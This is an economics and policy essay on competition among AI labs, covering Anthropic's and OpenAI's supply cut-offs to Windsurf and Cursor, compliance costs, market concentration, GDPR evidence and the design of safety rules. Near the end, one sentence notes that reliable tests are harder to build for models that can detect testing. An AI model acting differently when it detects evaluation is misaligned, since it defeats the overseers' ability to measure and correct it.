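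Dominance would also be hard to establish. EU courts generally presume it when a company has at least half of a market. Menlo puts Anthropic's share of companies' API spending at 55%, up from 40% a year earlier, against 31% for OpenAI. But Menlo's survey was American, and a court might define the market differently, for instance by including models that companies run themselves. Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in the same year, which suggests that customers can leave a supplier quickly. A lab couldn't avoid a finding of dominance simply by arguing that the market is new, because the court in *TeliaSonera* rejected that argument.

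### Can a safety rule hurt a competitor?

A company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs by more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983).

Suppose a lab and several startups all sell coding tools for $100 a month. A new rule costs the lab $2 per subscriber and the startups $10. If the startups raise their prices by $6, the lab can do the same and make $4 more per subscriber. The lab gains whenever it can raise its price by more than its average cost rises without losing customers. It doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would to drive the startups out with low prices.

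The theory fits a lab that also supplies the startups less well. Suppose the lab gains $4 million a month from its own million subscribers, but makes $30 a month on the tokens used by each of the startups' customers. If more than about 133,000 of those customers switch to products that don't use its models, the lab loses money overall.

Identity checks, data storage and vetting could all raise rivals' costs in this way, whether or not the lab intended it. Motives are hard to prove, so more useful questions are whether the lab's own product has to follow the same rule and whether a less restrictive measure would reduce the risk as well. A filter that checks every request to a model, including those from the lab's own coding agent, applies the same rule to everyone. It may still burden a startup more, since the lab can adjust the filter when it interferes with the lab's own product.

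Anthropic's rule on storing data from its Fable models does worse, because companies that use Claude directly can opt out more easily than startups that build products on it. A less restrictive option was also possible, storing the data in the customer's own cloud account, and Anthropic is now developing it. The unequal treatment was therefore probably a side effect of introducing the rule quickly, but a startup could have lost customers in the meantime.

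A Claude subscription covers Anthropic's own tools, but its use in other developers' tools is limited. In July, the open-source coding agent Pi displayed a warning that Claude use in third-party tools "is billed per token", as Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) shows. This limit has no obvious safety purpose, and the policy seems unsettled, since Anthropic has dropped one plan to bill for such use.

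### Windsurf and Cursor

In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor, less than a week's notice that it was withdrawing almost all access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that this was the main reason and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

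The shortage is a weak explanation for singling out one customer. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and its users could still use Claude with their own API keys, which also uses chips. Neither of Kaplan's reasons was about safety.

Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that, as far as anyone publicly knew, Windsurf was still independent. The American Bazaar reports that Windsurf had already gone without direct access to Claude 4 on launch day. Windsurf responded by removing direct access to the older Claude models for free users and offering Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount. It had lost its most important models over a rumoured sale to OpenAI that was never completed. Cognition bought the company that July.

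Cursor had more warning. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12, the longest notice their contract provided. It would not supply new models, including Astra, in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI can't be confident that SpaceX will obey its terms. Twitter and xAI are both now part of SpaceX. Twitter had broken an earlier contract, and Elon Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also says it is more accountable for how customers use a model as capable as Astra.

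This explanation combines safety and business reasons. Musk's admission was about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and a model trained this way may lack the original's safeguards. But OpenAI would have a business reason to prevent distillation even if it were harmless.

When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build, and on December 2 OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, adds Astra and strengthens protections around the use of the models' outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

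The agreement shows that by December there was a less restrictive way to deal with the risk. OpenAI says technical progress by both companies made the agreement possible, so that option may not have existed in August. But even under the original plan, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. Their requests and the models' answers would presumably still have passed through Cursor's software, so the cut-off would not have removed the risk of copying.

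Neither startup would have had an easy case in court. US courts rarely force a company to sell to a competitor. In the EU, a company that has lost its supply usually has to show that the supply is indispensable. That would have been hard for both startups, because Windsurf had Gemini and Cursor's users relied little on OpenAI's models by September.

### What startups have tried

**Training their own models** is the most direct way out of a margin squeeze, and it has worked for Cursor and Harvey. But only 10% of AI developers did post-training (further training of an existing model) in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those that did relied on outside partners. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported these figures, which come from Menlo, in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Cursor used the hosting company Fireworks for part of its reinforcement learning.

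A startup that relies on open models also depends on someone continuing to publish good ones. Chinese developers, whose models account for 89% of what US companies spend on open-weight models, could stop releasing new ones. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and Nicolas calculates that Anthropic and OpenAI release new models about every eight weeks, so a startup using open models tends to be about two releases behind.

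Monasterio, who runs the insurance AI company Kalepa, argues that startups survive when they have data or knowledge that general-purpose models lack. This is plausible, but Monasterio has a stake in the argument because Kalepa hopes to survive the same way. The data also often belongs to the customer, who can give it to a lab as well.

Rojas observes that once engineers have built their tests and review process around one assistant, they find it hard to switch. This gives an advantage to whichever company gets there first. It helped Cursor when it was ahead and now helps Claude Code.

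A startup competing with a lab can move into regulated work such as healthcare. If it has already paid for audits, documentation and a quality system, it has an advantage over a lab starting from nothing, though a lab can easily afford to catch up. Healthcare is one of the largest markets for AI applications outside the labs' own products, at $3.7 billion according to Menlo. Abridge, which writes up doctors' conversations with patients, has more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

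Established software companies may be a greater threat to startups than the labs are. In human resources, where hiring tools face the EU's high-risk rules, these companies receive 68% of AI spending, and their share is growing. They already have customers' records and trust, so the regulation that protects startups from labs can also protect established companies from startups.

Selling to SpaceX brought Cursor's owners $60 billion and gave Cursor access to SpaceX's chips. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor had already released Grok 4.5, a model it built with SpaceX's AI division, in July. But the sale also let OpenAI cancel its contract with Cursor, under a clause that allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of ownership. A startup that hopes to sell itself should try to remove such a clause, or at least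 get a long notice period, especially if the likely buyer is another lab.

### Will the labs absorb most applications?

Monasterio expects the labs to enter nearly every category of software because they have to grow fast enough to pay for their computing. Anthropic's commitments of roughly $900 billion make that easy to believe. He also claims a frontier model could rebuild some startups' products from a single prompt, now or within six months. Falling model prices won't protect those startups, because lower prices also make it cheaper for a lab to offer the same product.

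Many companies have grown anyway. SaaStr's *Top 10 Learnings from Sapphire Ventures 2026 Software x AI Report* counts more than 80 "AI-native" companies with over $100 million in annual recurring revenue, including Harvey, Lovable and Replit. The count is generous because it includes Claude Code, a lab's own product, and Palantir, which is more than twenty years old. It also measures revenue, not profit, and Harvey was selling at a loss as recently as June.

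Menlo points out that, even excluding the labs' own products, the largest application markets are the ones the labs target most. That suggests a lab's arrival doesn't destroy a market for everyone else, although labs and startups may both go where customers spend the most.

In coding, fast market growth has hidden the independent companies' loss of market share. Their share fell from about 78% to 30% in a year, but the market grew 7.7-fold, so their sales nearly tripled. If the market had only doubled, a 30% share would have been worth about $2.7 billion, less than the $3.5 billion they sold in 2025.

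## Do safety requirements concentrate the market?

Today's safety laws probably do little to concentrate the market for frontier models, because training costs already limit it to a handful of labs. The risk is greater for startups that sell high-risk products and for developers that publish their models' weights. Europe's data protection law reduced the number of apps and startup investments, and briefly strengthened the largest suppliers of web technology.

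### A $10 million bill

Suppose complying with a safety law costs every AI company $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of Anthropic's $67.8 billion in revenue, and half the revenue of a startup with $20 million. The last column shows the result if the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
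|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $100 million | 10% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $67.8 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The 50% figure overstates the cost of complying with most laws, because a small startup would assign one or two people to the work instead of twenty. But even $1 million would be 5% of the startup's revenue, which could be all of its profit.

A threshold spares small companies but gives those just below it a reason to stay there. A company with $499 million in revenue and a 10% operating margin earns about $50 million. If it sells $2 million more, it owes the full $10 million and earns about $40 million. It needs roughly $599 million in revenue to earn as much as it did below the threshold. Getting there takes about five months at 50% annual growth but almost two years at 10%, so a slower-growing company might prefer to turn customers away.

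Few companies will face this choice under the California and New York laws, because the laws also apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains at that scale with so little revenue is probably growing fast on investors' money, and it is unlikely to stop growing because of $10 million. But a lab that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing would be exempt from most of the duties, however dangerous its model.

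### Why the frontier has so few labs

A sunk cost is money that a company can't recover if it leaves the market. In some industries, this cost is largely set by technology, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. As such a market grows, more companies can afford to enter. In other industries, companies choose how much to sink into advertising or research, and they spend more as the market grows because there is more to win. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton called this second kind endogenous sunk costs. His theory explains why an industry can stay concentrated however large it becomes, and he tested it on twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

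Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models, whatever the price, and identical labs each decide how much to produce. In a textbook model of this competition, each lab's yearly profit before fixed costs is total spending divided by the square of the number of labs. Five labs would earn $4 billion each, and six would earn $2.8 billion each. If each lab's fixed costs are $3.5 billion a year, the market can support only five labs.

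| Size of market | Fixed costs per lab | Labs that can cover their costs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3.5 billion | 5 |
| $400 billion | $3.5 billion | 10 |
| $400 billion | $14 billion | 5 |
| $100 billion | $3.51 billion (with $10 million of compliance) | 5 |
| $100 billion | $3.85 billion (with 10% more for safety) | 5 |
| $100 billion | $4.2 billion (with 20% more for safety) | 4 |

The number of labs doesn't change when the market and research spending both quadruple, and paperwork doesn't change it either. A safety programme that raised every lab's fixed costs by 20% would push the fifth lab out of the market, but only because that lab was already close to losing money.

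Real markets seem to follow the general pattern. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found that minimum concentration was lower where companies couldn't choose their sunk costs, and fell faster there as markets grew.

Frontier training looks like the endogenous kind, since only the fear that a competitor will do the same forces a lab to spend several times as much on its next model. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found significant barriers to entry for the most advanced models, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described fierce competition and counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could still enter the market.

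They still saw growing pressure towards monopoly. If the cost of a frontier model rises faster than the market grows, the market can support fewer labs each year. Recently the market may have grown faster than costs. Companies' spending on AI coding tools rose more than sevenfold in a year, while estimates of annual growth in training costs range from about twofold to 3.5-fold. But coding tools are only one fast-growing product, so they are weak evidence about the whole market.

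Tough price competition also leaves room for fewer labs, because each one has less profit to cover its fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's 85% gross margin in the first half of 2026 suggests this is no longer true of the most popular models.

Market shares suggest that the market for AI model services has become less concentrated, but that a few companies still dominate it. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090 three years later. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and China's DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% in 18 months. But the four largest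 companies still had 81% of the market.

The index is much higher, about 4,070, when calculated from the shares in Menlo Ventures' survey of US companies, where Anthropic alone has 55% of API spending. The two sources measure different markets, and Menlo's survey matters more to an American startup choosing a supplier.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes some economists' comparison of AI to railways, which were expensive to build and cheap to run, and to social networks, which improve as more people join. The comparison to social networks does seem weak because, as Korinek and Vipra point out, one ChatGPT user gains little directly when another joins, although the company may gain some training data.

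Korinek and Vipra worry more about a different feedback loop. A lab with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster and pull further ahead. If labs keep their strongest models internal for safety reasons, nobody else can buy that advantage. That could concentrate the market much more than a $10 million compliance bill. For a new lab that spends $7.2 billion on research computing, the bill would equal only 0.14% of that spending.

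### What Europe's data protection law did

AI laws are too new for economists to have studied their effects on competition as closely as those of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. The GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they process and to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using it. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

**Web technology.** Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, host videos and count visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018, browsing each site as if from France. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors, which raised market concentration by 17%. Most of that increase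 came from Google and Facebook gaining relative to other vendors.

By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared overall, but advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret because regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020 and vendor use had already been growing for years. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, a separate study of 110,000 websites by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, also found higher concentration, so the initial rise is fairly well established.

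*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new entry fell by 47.2%.

The apps that left had few users, so few people missed them. The fall in new apps did more harm because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, not counting any gain in privacy.

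The law covered apps anywhere in the world that had European users, so there was no good comparison group. Entry also halved in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policy is unlikely to explain the fall in new apps. The Apple data don't cover exits, however, and Google could have removed some of the missing apps in a clean-up. In a survey of 650 German developers, only one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, though the survey didn't include developers who had left the business.

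Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in Europe and the US between January 2014 and April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the monthly number of European deals fell by 26.1% relative to the US, and by about 30% for companies up to three years old.

Measuring Europe's fall in deals relative to the US can exaggerate the loss if deals move from Europe to the US. If each has 100 deals and ten move, Europe has lost 10% of its deals but has fallen 18% relative to the US. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave similar results, so deals moving to the US can't be the whole explanation.

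Later work suggests that foreign investors became more cautious. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared industries on both sides of the Atlantic that use a lot of personal data with others that use less. In the European industries most exposed to the law, funding rounds with US investors but no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to the others.

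### Which effects AI rules could repeat

The results for apps probably don't apply to laws aimed at frontier labs. The GDPR covered one-person developers as well as Google, while the US state laws put most of their duties on a few very large companies. The GDPR also reduced what companies could earn from data. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A law that requires a lab to publish a safety framework doesn't reduce the revenue of the startups that use its models.

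The EU's rules for high-risk products are more similar. They cover small companies, and complying could initially cost a hiring startup more than a tenth of its revenue. It is also hard to predict which hiring tools will succeed, so the rules could prevent some valuable products along with many that would have failed. But fewer companies sell hiring tools than apps, and most already have investors and staff, so it is unlikely that a third of them would leave.

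Businesses buying AI could easily come to prefer large vendors, as websites did. A bank that has to document its AI system may choose the lab with the best paperwork, even if a smaller supplier's model is equally safe. Johnson and colleagues found that vendor concentration rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that businesses' choices mattered more than consumers'. A startup could lose sales this way even if it has no legal duties itself.

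Investors could also react the same way again, especially while companies don't know what a rule requires. A startup raising money while the EU's high-risk rules are delayed can't tell investors exactly what compliance will cost.

Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with a small share of European users cut more vendors than those with a large share. They suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked a lot to keep them. The AI Act also ties fines to worldwide revenue. A US startup with 2% of its sales in Europe might leave the market rather than risk 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would reduce competition in Europe without making the startup's product safer.

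### The charge that labs want a moat

Critics accuse the largest labs of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the companies those rules are supposed to control. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, responded to Amodei's September essay by arguing that the industry's calls for safety look like a disguised anti-competitive scheme. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Gomez objects to letting "market-dominant" labs "define the rules and safety standards". An analyst told the Associated Press that the top companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat".

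The critics point to the labs' requests for an antitrust exemption and to a standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning. Smaller companies and open-weight developers fear that this body could exclude them. This is evidence that the labs have a motive and an opportunity to shut out competitors. An internal document setting out a plan to do so would be much stronger evidence, but none seems to have become public. Gomez has an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes with these labs.

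One reply is that the state laws exempt most of the companies they would supposedly keep out. Some large AI companies also lobbied against New York's RAISE Act, which suggests they didn't see that law as protection. Their lobbying is weak evidence of why labs propose other laws, though, because a lab can oppose a rule that costs it money and still support one that costs its competitors more.

Labs also have reason to want rules now because a serious accident could bring much harsher ones. Suppose a lab expects a 5% chance each year of an accident that leads to restrictions costing it $20 billion. If modest industry-wide rules halved that chance, they would be worth $500 million a year to the lab, even if no competitor left the market. Outsiders can't tell this motive from an attempt at regulatory capture.

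The details of a proposal are a better guide to its effect on competition than the motives behind it. Transparency laws do little to protect established labs from new competitors, because anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford the paperwork. Requiring a licence before each release would protect them much more. If a new lab spends $200 million a month and has nothing else to sell, a three-month review costs it $600 million. An established lab can keep selling its previous model while it waits.

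### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight developer can test a model before release and publish the results as easily as any other lab. After release, it can't monitor or recall users' copies, so under a duty to report incidents it could report only those it hears about. A duty to monitor all use, or to be able to shut down every copy, would in effect ban open release.

Such a ban would hurt followers more than leaders. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta's first Llama model was clearly behind the frontier in 2023, and that giving it away was Meta's only way to matter in the market. Startups would also lose an alternative that limits what the labs can charge them. A US ban would not stop Chinese developers from publishing models, though it might stop American startups from using them. Mills cites a report by the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading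 Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the year to June 2026.

There is still a serious case for restricting some open models. Korinek and Vipra favour open models on competition grounds, but accept that open release would no longer be feasible if the models posed severe safety risks. If a model could help someone cause a pandemic, lower token prices for startups would not justify releasing it.

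A less drastic rule would require developers to sell access to a capable model through their own API for six months before publishing its weights. During that time, they could watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. The best open models, which now trail closed ones by about four months, would trail by about ten. The extra delay would matter a lot to a security startup but very little to one that sorts customers' emails. The rule would not help if the model became dangerous only after users retrained it.

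### Rules that make entry easier

Some safety rules make it cheaper to enter the market. Suppose every lab has to spend $5 million designing its own tests for biological weapons, so a new lab pays as much as Anthropic. If a public institute developed the tests instead and any lab could run them for $500,000, the new lab would save $4.5 million and customers could compare the results. New labs can also copy published safety frameworks. Korinek and Vipra think the AI Act's transparency rules could help smaller companies understand established models and compete with them, but warn that the paperwork could make competing harder.

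Standards can also make it easier for a small lab to win customers. A bank that would otherwise choose the most famous lab might trust an unfamiliar one that has passed a well-known test. But this depends on who writes the test. Someone who assumes that developers can monitor every user would write a test that all open-weight models fail, including harmless ones.

Outside evaluation creates business for new companies. After the GDPR took effect, websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled, while their use of every other kind of vendor fell. AI evaluators could grow similarly, but they may not be very independent. Madison Mills of Axios reports concern about their close ties to the labs, with which they share investors and funders. If the law required every lab to hire an approved evaluator and only two were approved, those two would become a new bottleneck.

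Suppliers of safety technology have an interest in stricter rules too. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes hardware for protecting data while it is in use, has urged the US government to favour hardware-enforced protections for AI agents. This may be a good idea, but the companies that sell such hardware would benefit if it became compulsory.

Competition can make AI safer. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* argues that competition would keep the US industry from becoming a "digital monoculture" and make the country more resilient. If every hospital used one lab's model, a single flaw or government order could affect all of them at once. With several suppliers, some hospitals' models would keep working. But with more labs in a close race, each may take more risks, as Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023.

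### Choosing a design

The table compares some possible rules. Its entries are judgements about likely effects, since nobody has tested most of these designs on AI companies.

| Design | Safety | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Same duties for every AI company | Covers everyone, including many companies that pose little danger | Hardest on small companies |
| Duties above a revenue threshold | Misses dangerous models from labs with few sales | Spares small companies, but discourages growth near the line |
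| Duties for models with dangerous capabilities | Covers dangerous models whoever makes them | Little effect if testing is cheap and quick |
| Licence before each release | Can stop a dangerous model before anyone buys it | Delays hurt new labs most |
| Ban on open weights | Prevents copies that nobody can recall | Removes startups' main alternative to the labs |
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Slows AI-driven progress | Probably helps followers catch up |

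The last design is an exception to the idea that safety rules protect the leaders, because the lab whose new model speeds up research the most loses the most by waiting. By contrast, a limit on the size of training runs could stop a newcomer from overtaking the leaders by spending more, as xAI tried to do.

Duties based on dangerous capabilities seem the best of these options because they depend on the harm a model could do rather than on who sells it. But they require reliable tests, which are harder to design for models that can detect testing. Until better tests exist, training compute is a crude but easy way to decide which models need a closer look.

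A law can also avoid a sudden jump in costs by phasing in requirements. A lab might have to publish risk reports once its revenue passes $500 million, but admit outside evaluators only once it passes $1 billion, unless its model is dangerous enough to need them sooner.

How labs split the cost of public testing also affects how heavily it falls on smaller labs. If Anthropic and a lab with $1 billion in revenue split the cost of a $100 million programme equally, the smaller lab would pay $50 million, or 5% of its revenue. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the smaller lab would pay about $1.5 million, and Anthropic would still pay only 0.15% of its revenue.
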